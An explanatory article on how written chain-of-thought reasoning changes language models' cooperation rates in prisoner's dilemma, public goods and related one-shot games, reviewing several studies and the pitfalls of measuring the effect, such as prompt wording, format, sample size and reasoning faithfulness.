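# How chain-of-thought reasoning changes language models' choices in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games

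## The games, and the two ways a model can answer

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players gets more by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both get less when both act selfishly than when neither does. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied it since the 1950s as a model of why people fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them all. In the last few years, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same game.

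A model can answer with a bare choice or write out its reasoning first, and the two can lead to different choices. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning from five families. In every family, the models with reasoning cooperated less. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the game, reasoning in writing. All except GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, chose the selfish option almost every time.

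### Dominance in the prisoner's dilemma

Historians usually credit the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

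Li and Shirado use points instead of prison terms. Two players start with 100 points each and choose at the same time between Option A, giving all 100 to the partner, who receives double the amount, and Option B, keeping them. If both give, each ends with 200. If neither gives, each ends with 100. If only one gives, that player ends with 0 and the partner ends with 300.

| A player's choice | Points if the partner gives | Points if the partner keeps |
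|---|---|---|
| Give | 200 | 0 |
| Keep | 300 | 100 |

Keeping earns a player 100 points more than giving in either column. It is therefore the dominant option, meaning that it earns more than the alternative whatever the other players do. A player defects by taking the dominant option and cooperates by taking the option that is better for the group. A model's cooperation rate is the share of trials or rounds in which it cooperates.

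Some games of cooperation have no dominant option. In the stag hunt, which Kundu and colleagues also tested, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone fails and would have done better catching a hare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the right choice depends on what the other hunter will do.

The general form of the game has four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to the one who cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma, and here they are 300, 200, 100 and 0. Defecting is dominant because T > R and P > S, but R > P means both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy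 points out that to follow the argument for defecting, players need to know only their own payoffs, not how the other player values the outcomes or whether the other player is rational.

Some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Li and Shirado's game meets this condition, because two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 150 points a round each, while two who always cooperated would each earn 200.

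### The same problem in a group

The public goods game extends the problem to more players. In Li and Shirado's version, each of four players has 100 points and either contributes all of them to a common project or keeps them. The project doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four players, including those who contributed nothing. Each contribution of 100 points therefore becomes 200 and returns 50 to the player who made it.

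| A player's choice | No other contributes | One other | Two others | All three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Keep | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping earns 50 more in every column, so it is again dominant. But each player ends with 100 if all four keep and 200 if all four contribute. This makes the game a dominance dilemma, in which every player has a dominant option but all do worse if everyone takes it than if no one does. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case.

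Economists measure the temptation not to contribute by the marginal per capita return, the amount a contributor gets back for each unit contributed. With n players and a multiplier m, it equals m/n, which is 2/4 or 0.5 in Li and Shirado's game. A contributor loses by contributing if the return is below 1, and the group gains if m is above 1, so the dilemma exists for any multiplier between 1 and n. Kundu and colleagues use three players and a multiplier of 1.5. The return is again 0.5, but the group has less to gain because each point contributed brings the other players 1 point in total, compared with 1.5 in Li and Shirado's game.

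People often cooperate in these games even though defecting is dominant. *Public Goods*, a survey of laboratory experiments (Ledyard, 1993), opens with almost the same game, in which four students hold 5 dollars each and may contribute any part of it. Such groups typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the total. In an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) that Ledyard describes, groups of four contributed on average 19 per cent of their holdings when the return was 0.3 and 57 per cent when it was 0.75, although contributing nothing was dominant in both cases. Dominance depends only on which option pays more, but human players also respond to how much more it pays. A language model might too, which is a reason to be careful when comparing cooperation rates across experiments with different payoffs.

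### What dominance settles

Suppose the partner in the two-player game gives with probability p. A player who gives can expect 200p points, and a player who keeps can expect 300p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 200p. Keeping yields 100 more expected points whatever p is, so a player who wants as many points as possible should keep.

This settles the matter for a one-shot game, one that the players play once, between independent and self-interested players. It does so on three assumptions:

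- There are no future rounds, so no one can later reward or punish a choice.
- There is no link between the players' choices.
- Neither player has any concern for the other's payoff.

The calculation uses the same p in both lines, which assumes that the partner's choice isn't linked to the player's. If the partner were, say, a copy of the same model and likely to choose alike, p would differ between the lines. The argument also fails when the game is repeated, since a partner may respond to a player who keeps today by keeping tomorrow.

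Strictly speaking, a table of points is a prisoner's dilemma only for players who want nothing but their own points, because concern for the other's payoff changes the game. Giving costs the giver 100 points and brings the partner 200, so a player who values the partner's points more than half as much as its own prefers to give. In the public goods game the threshold is a third, because a contributor loses 50 and the other three gain 150 between them. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* states the same condition for its example of farmers who share an irrigation project, where not contributing is dominant if they care only about their own money.

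Experimenters often don't tell a language model what goal to pursue. Li and Shirado gave their models the rules but no goal, and added that "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" were uncertain. They left the future open because people tend to behave differently when they know that a round is the last. A model that cooperates under this prompt may be allowing for later rounds, or applying a norm of generosity that it learned in training. Its choice involves no arithmetic mistake and breaks no instruction. Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, told each model to maximise its own points in a single decision. Defecting follows from that instruction as long as the players choose independently.

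Neither defecting nor cooperating is simply the correct answer to these games, so a fall in the cooperation rate is not by itself a gain in competence. Li and Shirado regard cooperation as part of what they call social intelligence, but warn that free riders exploit those who give unconditionally and that cooperation among people with harmful aims may do damage.

### Direct answers and chains of thought

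A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each token from all the text before it, including its own output. A direct answer is a choice the model gives without writing any reasoning first, so any computation behind the choice happens inside the network. A chain of thought is text the model writes, step by step, before it gives its answer. That text becomes part of the input to the choice, so it can influence it. An explanation added after the choice can't influence that choice, so it is not a chain of thought, even if it looks like one.

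Researchers can obtain a chain of thought by asking for one. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o fill in two fields, a list of reasoning steps and then a conclusion, and repeated the request whenever it gave the wrong number of steps. In one trial of the public goods game with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, and compared the two. Its last step took account of uncertainty and of maximising self-interest, although the game prompt had not mentioned self-interest.

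A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. Its developers have trained it to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach good results. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The extra writing takes time. In an early version of their study, Li and Shirado measured an average of 25.89 seconds per response for o1, compared with 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o.

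Some reasoning models have a setting that turns the reasoning off, so an experimenter can compare the same model with and without it. Others have only a setting for effort, like the levels in OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Some of the strongest models no longer have an off switch. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*, developers cannot turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, though they still can in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the highest effort levels. Even with the feature on, these models may skip reasoning when a request looks simple. A prisoner's dilemma takes only a few lines to state, so an experimenter has to check that the model reasoned.

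### How much of the reasoning anyone can read

A reasoning trace is the chain of thought recorded for one answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher describes traces as ordinary text that a model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer, and that software then routes into a separate channel. The company that runs the model decides whether outsiders can read the text.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, can record the whole trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this with the company's own open-weight models, and adds that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer the feature for now. Users of two hosted models, o3 and o4-mini, get only a summary of the trace, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

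Anthropic never returns the raw text of its models' reasoning. Users receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. They pay for the full reasoning in both cases, so a researcher can still estimate its length. Researchers can ask for the reasoning in the visible reply, but Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse.

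### Changing the answer and explaining it

Suppose a model cooperates in 90 of 100 direct answers but only 20 of 100 answers after a chain of thought, with the prompt otherwise the same. Reasoning has then changed the model's choices, but the comparison does not show whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports the considerations that produced the answer. The chain of thought may state the dominance argument perfectly even if something else determined the choice.

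Li and Shirado's prompts may be an example. The prompts always list cooperating as Option A and defecting as Option B, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that models may favour an option because of its position in the list. A model that leans towards the second option could choose B for that reason and still write a sound paragraph about payoffs.

Conversely, a model's reasoning can be faithful without changing its choice. A model might defect in every direct answer and in every answer after reasoning, while its written steps accurately describe the comparison of payoffs that drives the choice in both cases. Because effect and faithfulness can each occur without the other, they require different evidence. Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing cooperation rates with and without reasoning. To test faithfulness, they have to intervene, for example by altering the prompt or the trace and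 checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

Reading traces is no substitute for such tests. Counting how often models mention self-interest or fairness measures only what they write, which may not be what determined their choice. Summaries of traces add another problem, because the model that wrote the summary may have left out the deciding consideration.

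## How experiments isolate the effect of reasoning

The effect of reasoning on a model's choices is its cooperation rate with reasoning minus its rate without. In the earlier example, the model cooperated 20 per cent of the time with reasoning and 90 per cent without, so the effect is −70 percentage points. This difference can be attributed to reasoning alone only if the two conditions are otherwise identical, but in all six designs that researchers use, something else can differ.

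| How the experimenter varies reasoning | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasoning, or for an answer at once | Model, game | Wording of the request |
| Set the number of reasoning steps | Model, game | Wording, and which answers count |
| Ask the model to reconsider | Model, game | A hint that the first answer was wrong |
| Switch a thinking mode on or off | Model, game, wording | What training did to each mode |
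| Compare a reasoning model with a sibling | Game, wording | The model's training |
| Cut a trace short and force an answer | Model, prompt, reasoning up to the cut | The interruption |

### Six ways to vary the reasoning

A prompt that asks a model to reason can also influence what it reasons about. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) told models to think step by step "using Theory of Mind and planning ahead", which directs them towards the opponent and later rounds. The measured effect of reasoning also depends on how the prompt asks for it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of a model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Their score runs from 0, when both players always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate. With the same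 payoffs throughout, Llama-3-70B scored 2.00 when asked only for an action, 0.00 when asked to reason step by step, and 0.93 when asked to reason privately before committing.

Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o for chains of different lengths to see whether more reasoning has more effect. They treat the number of steps as a measure of how much the model deliberates, not how well, but a model can reach fifteen steps by splitting one argument into smaller pieces. Repeating the request until the model produces the right number of steps also discards some answers. If the discarded answers tend to contain different choices from the rest, the cooperation rate shifts for a reason unrelated to deliberation.

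Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o's first answer back into the conversation and asked the model to reconsider it. People usually ask for a second answer when they dislike the first, so a model trained on human text may take the request as a hint to change its answer. GPT-4o had also cooperated in nearly every first answer, so almost any change had to be towards defection. Repeating the test with first answers that defect would show whether reconsidering favours defection or just change.

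Experiments can switch a hybrid model's thinking phase on or off while keeping the same parameters, but the "off" setting doesn't always remove the reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition mathematics problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

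Further training can also change how a model behaves with thinking turned off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, examined three hybrid models after further training in the no-thinking mode alone. The training moved the models' internal activity in that mode towards the pattern of the thinking mode. When the researchers reversed this shift in nine versions that had improved at mathematics, between 42 and 79 per cent of the improvement disappeared. Turning thinking off may therefore have different effects in two versions of one model. These results come from hard mathematics, and models may do less stray reasoning in a game that takes a few lines to state. Experimenters can check this by measuring the length of the answers.

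Some experiments compare a reasoning model with a closely related model that lacks built-in reasoning, such as o1 with GPT-4o. Li and Shirado assume that the models in such pairs share their base training data and architecture because they came out within months of each other. Even if this is right, the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model changes its parameters, which could change its choices when it writes no reasoning. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the reasoning and the training for it.

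An early-answer probe interrupts a reasoning trace and makes the model answer at that point. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the researchers did this to DeepSeek-R1 by inserting the marker that ends its thinking, followed by the opening of an answer field. They then let the model produce one token and recorded the probability of each answer option. Cutting the trace at the very start makes the reasoning model answer directly, so no sibling model is needed for comparison. But the method requires the raw trace, which in practice means an open-weight model, and the model's training may not have covered answering from an unfinished argument.

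### An effect of zero can hide many changed answers

An experimenter might write 100 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with different payoffs and stories, and collect one direct answer and one reasoned answer to each.

| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 25 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 25 |
| Defect | Defect | 25 |

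Suppose a model answers 100 versions of a prisoner's dilemma, once directly and once after reasoning. It cooperates 50 per cent of the time in both conditions, so reasoning has no net effect on the cooperation rate, but its answer changes on 50 versions. Two very different models could produce these results. Model A picks at random with or without reasoning, cooperating half the time on every version. Its direct and reasoned answers differ on about 50 versions by chance, and reasoning has no effect. Model B always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so reasoning causes all 50 changes, 25 from cooperation to defection and 25 from defection to cooperation.

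Researchers cannot distinguish the two models from one answer per condition, but they can from 20. Model A will cooperate in roughly 10 of 20 answers to every version in both conditions. Between conditions, Model B will go from 20 cooperative answers to none on some versions and from none to 20 on others.

Let pᵢ be the chance that a model cooperates when it answers version i directly, and qᵢ the chance that it cooperates after reasoning. The average of qᵢ − pᵢ is zero for both models. The average of |qᵢ − pᵢ|, which ignores direction, is 0 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B. With 20 answers per condition, sampling noise would raise the estimate for Model A from 0 to about 0.13. The experimenter can measure that noise by collecting a second batch of direct answers and comparing it with the first.

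### What 10 trials and 100 trials can show

A rate estimated from n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 trials and 16 for 10. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The formula fails when the observed rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. For example, 10 cooperative answers out of 10 would give a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses it to compare 25 models.

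| Cooperative answers | 95 per cent Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 to 60 per cent |
| 5 of 10 | 24 to 76 per cent |
| 100 of 100 | 96 to 100 per cent |
| 10 of 10 | 72 to 100 per cent |

The effect of reasoning is a difference between two rates, so errors in either rate affect it. When both rates are near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way with 100 trials per condition. With 10 trials per condition it is about 44 points, so only a very large effect can be detected.

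These calculations assume independent trials, but the rounds of a repeated game are not independent. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step, its score on their scale from 0 to 2 averaged 0.44 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Some runs evidently contained far more cooperation than others. The experiment therefore provides ten independent observations of how a game develops rather than 500 independent observations of a choice.

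### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Ordinary models often reason in their visible answers without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 29 open-weight models questions in mathematics and logic. Even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models wrote more than a few words about a third of the time. In the main experiment, 44 to 68 per cent of answers this long contained a step of reasoning, depending on the question set.

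Ariel and colleagues compared these requested answers with forced ones, in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought raised the accuracy of the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Of 20 published comparisons they reviewed, only four had constrained the direct answer.

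Reasoning in supposedly direct answers would also shrink the measured effect on cooperation. If a share w of these answers contains reasoning, and the choices in that share resemble those made after a requested chain of thought, the measured effect is 1 − w times the true one. If the true cooperation rates are 90 per cent without reasoning and 20 per cent with it, and w is one third, the measured rate for direct answers is 67 per cent and the effect shrinks from −70 percentage points to −47. Where the model's interface permits, researchers can prevent this by forcing the answer, for example by writing "I choose Option" and allowing one more token.

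The required output format can also determine whether a model reasons before choosing. Li and Shirado's format put the reasoning first, but *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked for an action and then a short reason. If the software could not read an answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. In a study of reasoning, that rule could make reasoning appear to increase defection when it had not, because long answers are more likely to reach the length limit or break the format.

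### Where the model starts

When a model almost always or almost never cooperates without reasoning, its cooperation rate has little room to move in one direction, so a small change is weak evidence that reasoning does little. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, cooperated in 99.9 to 100 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds without reasoning, so reasoning could have raised their rates by at most 0.1 points. In Li and Shirado's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 answers given without reasoning, so reasoning could have lowered its rate by at most 3 points. If researchers can read the probabilities a model gives the two options, these may reveal a shift that a count of choices misses.

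The wording of a prompt can produce extreme cooperation rates. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked models only for direct answers and varied the prompt in stages. Three larger models cooperated in 89–100 per cent of rounds whether or not the prompt named the game or stated its equilibrium, and also after the payoffs were rescaled. When they renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", these models' rates fell to 36–52 per cent. The smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds when the prompt named the game and 51 per cent when it presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task.

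The name of a game and the labels on its options can change the apparent effect of reasoning. When Ong's prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo cooperated on the first move in all 20 runs, both with and without reasoning, so reasoning made no difference. With neutral wording and options called X and Y, reasoning raised GPT-4o's cooperation from 75 to 95 per cent and lowered Mistral-Nemo's from 100 to 89 per cent. With 20 runs per condition, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 20-point rise is about 21 points, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

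Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-round games, but in only 8.3 per cent of Affonso's trials, which used repeated games and randomly assigned abstract labels. Within Affonso's experiments, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated almost as often as the standard version (26.5 and 28.5 per cent).

The meaning of a fall in cooperation after reasoning depends on whether the prompt states a goal. If the prompt tells the model to maximise its points, as Kundu and colleagues' did, writing out its reasoning may help the model follow that instruction. Without a stated goal, the model may be adopting a different goal when it reasons. Pooling the two kinds of experiment would mix these explanations.

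Li and Shirado left open whether the players would interact again, which creates a similar ambiguity. A model might treat the game as part of a continuing relationship when it answers directly and as a single encounter when it reasons. Reasoning would then reduce cooperation by changing how the model interprets the game, even if the model still tended to cooperate in continuing relationships. Experimenters could test this by adding two versions of the prompt, one that rules out further interaction and one that gives the probability of another round.

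### Two audits of the same game

Two 2026 papers by the same four researchers, Ye, Cao and colleagues, measure how much prompt details alone can change cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* is a position paper that refers readers to *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* for a fuller empirical analysis. Both use the same four models, the same ten-round game and 30 runs per condition. Because they are parts of one project, they should not count as independent replications.

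*The Butterfly Effect* varied how the prompt was written. The model's persona, a self-interested strategic player, appeared as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The description of the game used standard terms, moral terms or terms of risk. The history of play appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The figures below give the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. Those marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

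| Model | Layout of the persona | Description of the game | History of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 19.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | 9.0 points (n.s.) | 13.8 points (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 points | 8.8 points | 1.0 points (n.s.) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the prompt was a paragraph and 23.0 per cent when it was a bulleted list. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, but wording alone cannot explain the drop, because a table with nearly the same phrases as the list left cooperation at about 97 per cent. The table is structured too, so a simple rule about structured prompts would not have predicted these results.

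Part of the shift came from the players' reactions to each other. The change from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. Such reactions could also magnify an effect of reasoning, so a single round or a fixed opponent is better for measuring how reasoning changes individual choices.

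Results from Ye and colleagues show that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can move cooperation by more than many effects that researchers might attribute to reasoning. They did not compare answers with and without reasoning, but any experiment that adds a request to reason also changes the prompt. Testing several wordings of both the reasoning request and the direct request would help to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of wording. Even a clean comparison may hold for only one version of the prompt. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 98 points when the persona was written as a paragraph, but by no more than 23 when it was a bulleted list.

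## One-shot games with and without reasoning

In Li and Shirado's first experiment, GPT-4o almost always cooperated in a one-round public goods game when it answered directly, but usually defected after writing out fifteen steps of reasoning. Their second experiment compared five model families. Reasoning made a large difference in three of them but hardly changed the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma in the other two. More recent models nearly always defect in one-shot games. But researchers have mostly had these models reason first and told them to maximise their own points, so it is hard to tell how they would answer directly and without a stated goal.

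### GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps

The first experiment used the four-player public goods game, with 100 trials in each condition. Without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials. The rate fell to a little under 40 per cent with five or six steps of reasoning, and was 33 per cent with fifteen steps.

Most of the fall had therefore happened by the fifth or sixth step. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 33 out of 100 is about 25 to 43 per cent, which includes the rate at five or six steps. Writing out several steps had a large effect, but there is no clear evidence that writing more had any further effect.

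The direct answers may also have differed from the reasoned ones in format. Li and Shirado write in their preprint that only the chain-of-thought trials required separate fields for the steps and the conclusion, and that the models otherwise answered in plain text. If the 96 per cent came from plain-text answers, the comparison changed the format as well as the reasoning. A stricter baseline would keep both fields and have GPT-4o fill the first with text unrelated to the game.

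Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer by adding: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered the cooperation rate by 57.7 per cent, to about 40 per cent. A model that chose at random when asked to reconsider would cooperate about half the time, and the confidence interval for 40 cooperative answers in 100 is 31 to 50 per cent. The drop may therefore show little more than that GPT-4o readily gives up its first answer. The result with fifteen steps is stronger evidence of a shift towards defection, because random choice would very rarely produce as few as 33 cooperative answers in 100.

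### Five pairs of models

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado gave both games to five pairs of models, again with 100 trials per game. The table lists the number of cooperative answers out of 100.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
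| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

The average fall in the prisoner's dilemma is 56 points, but three of the five pairs fell by 79 points or more and the other two fell by 3 and 4.

DeepSeek-V3's cooperation rate fell only slightly because it was already near zero, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost every time with or without reasoning. Li and Shirado report that Claude's small falls in both games are significant at the 5 per cent level, but their test is unreliable when rates are so close to 100 per cent. Fisher's exact test, which is reliable at such rates, gives p-values of 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.06 for the public goods game. Claude may have cooperated slightly less after reasoning,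 but the change was far smaller than in GPT-4o, Gemini or Qwen.

The Claude and Qwen pairs give the best evidence of cause and effect, because each compares one model with its thinking mode off and on rather than two separately trained models. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning thinking on lowered cooperation by 4 percentage points for Claude and by 100 for Qwen3-30B, which went from always cooperating to never cooperating. Since Qwen's change happened within one model, differences between separately trained models can't explain the whole pattern. But Claude's small drop shows that a thinking mode doesn't reliably lead to defection.

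The first experiment provides a rough check for the OpenAI pair. Fifteen steps of reasoning lowered GPT-4o's cooperation rate in the public goods game from 96 to 33 per cent, while o1 cooperated in 20 per cent of trials. Prompting GPT-4o to reason thus reproduced 63 of the 76 percentage points that separate the two models. Most of a gap this size can therefore arise without any further training, although this does not prove that o1 defects for the same reasons as GPT-4o.

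DeepSeek-V3's defections are harder to interpret because Li and Shirado did not require models to answer immediately. Their software read replies that contained only an option's name, and they used GPT-4o to find the choice in longer replies. They acknowledge that models without built-in reasoning sometimes produce answers that look reasoned. If DeepSeek-V3 often worked through the payoffs in its visible reply, its 3 per cent rate was measured after a short chain of thought, and the study has no answers from it without reasoning to compare with R1's. Li and Shirado have published their data, so anyone could check this.

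### Giving points away and paying to punish

Li and Shirado also used four games that are not dominance dilemmas, which help show whether reasoning simply made the models selfish.

- In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Nothing multiplies the gift, so the pair gains nothing overall.
- In the ultimatum game, the partner offers the model a share of 100 points, and the model names the lowest offer it would accept. If it rejects the offer, both get nothing.
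- In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. It can pay 6 points to take 30 away from the partner.
- In third-party punishment, the model can pay the same price to punish a player who took points from someone else.

A player who wanted only to maximise its points in a single encounter would give nothing, accept any positive offer and never pay to punish. Each table cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it. The first two columns show average points out of 100, and the last two show the number of trials out of 100 in which the model punished.

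| Pair | Points given (dictator) | Lowest offer accepted (ultimatum) | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50 / 42 | 10 / 7 | 13 / 4 | 98 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47 / 30 | 9 / 8 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 49 / 28 | 10 / 22 | 90 / 79 | 95 / 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41 / 32 | 20 / 22 | 92 / 74 | 97 / 100 |
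| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 50 / 10 | 28 / 21 | 96 / 57 | 100 / 59 |

With reasoning, all five models gave less in the dictator game and punished less when they were the victim. Li and Shirado describe the general pattern as a shift towards individual rationality, but note that the effect on punishment varies between games and models.

DeepSeek-R1 did not consistently maximise its own points. It defected in all 200 trials of the two dilemmas, but it gave away 28 points on average in the dictator game and gave up points to punish a wrong against a stranger in all 100 trials, although punishment earns nothing in a single encounter. DeepSeek-V3 similarly cooperated in only 3 prisoner's dilemmas but gave almost half its points to a partner who could offer nothing in return, so a general unwillingness to give cannot explain its defections.

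A fixed preference for Option B cannot explain both the models' defection in the dilemmas and their choices in the punishment games, where punishing, like cooperating, was always Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose Option A in at most 3 of 100 trials of each dilemma, but in 74 and 81 of 100 trials of the two punishment games. DeepSeek-R1 never chose it in the dilemmas but chose it in 79 and 100 of 100 trials of the punishment games.

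### When the future is uncertain

The uncertainty about future rounds in Li and Shirado's prompt affects whether defecting is in a player's own interest. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma another follows with probability δ, and that the partner gives until the model keeps its points, then always keeps. By keeping now, the model gains 100 points once, but in every later round it earns 100 points instead of 200. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the expected loss is 100δ/(1 − δ) points. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain when δ is one half or more.

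A model that saw an even chance of another round could therefore have a selfish reason to give, if it expected such a partner. Under this prompt, a model that answers directly and cooperates might serve its own long-term interests better than one that reasons and defects. In Li and Shirado's third experiment, a repeated public goods game, groups of o1 players did end with far fewer points than groups of GPT-4o players.

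Calling the reasoning models' choices rational therefore assumes that they were right to treat the round as the only one. However, in a preliminary test, Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more in the one-round public goods game when players started with more points. Keeping the points is the dominant choice at any starting amount, so o1 was not simply following the dominance argument.

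### Recent models told to maximise their points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in games that were clearly one-shot. These games were a baseline for the paper's main study of which arrangements, such as repetition or binding contracts, lead models to cooperate. Emanuel Tewolde also worked on the study by Kundu and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

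*CoopEval* uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which are Li and Shirado's payoffs divided by 100. Its public goods game is the three-player game that Kundu and colleagues used. It also includes the traveler's dilemma and a trust game, in which a player arrives at defection only after several steps of reasoning about what the other player will do.

Tewolde and colleagues told every model that its objective was to maximise its total points. Their prompts did not name the games and labelled the options A0 and A1. The model assigned a percentage to each option, and software then picked one at random using those percentages.

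| Model | How it answered | One-shot dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Built-in reasoning at low effort | Defected almost always |
| GPT-5.2 | Built-in reasoning at low effort | Defected almost always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | Built-in reasoning at medium effort | Defected almost always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | Output only, with no explanation | Defected almost always |
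| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning on request | Defected almost always |
| GPT-4o | Step-by-step reasoning on request | Cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 per cent in the public goods game |

The average payoffs confirm how rarely the newer models cooperated. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2, so the pair's total rises by 1. The average payoff per player is therefore 1 plus the cooperation rate. The six models averaged 1.097 points, so they cooperated in just under 10 per cent of choices. If all of that cooperation came from GPT-4o, its rate was about 58 per cent, close to the half that Tewolde and colleagues report. The same calculation for the public goods game gives GPT-4o a rate of about 20 per cent. In both games, this leaves almost no cooperation from the other five models. However, each combination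 of players met only three times, so there were only a few dozen decisions per model in each game, and a model that cooperated once in twenty rounds might not stand out.

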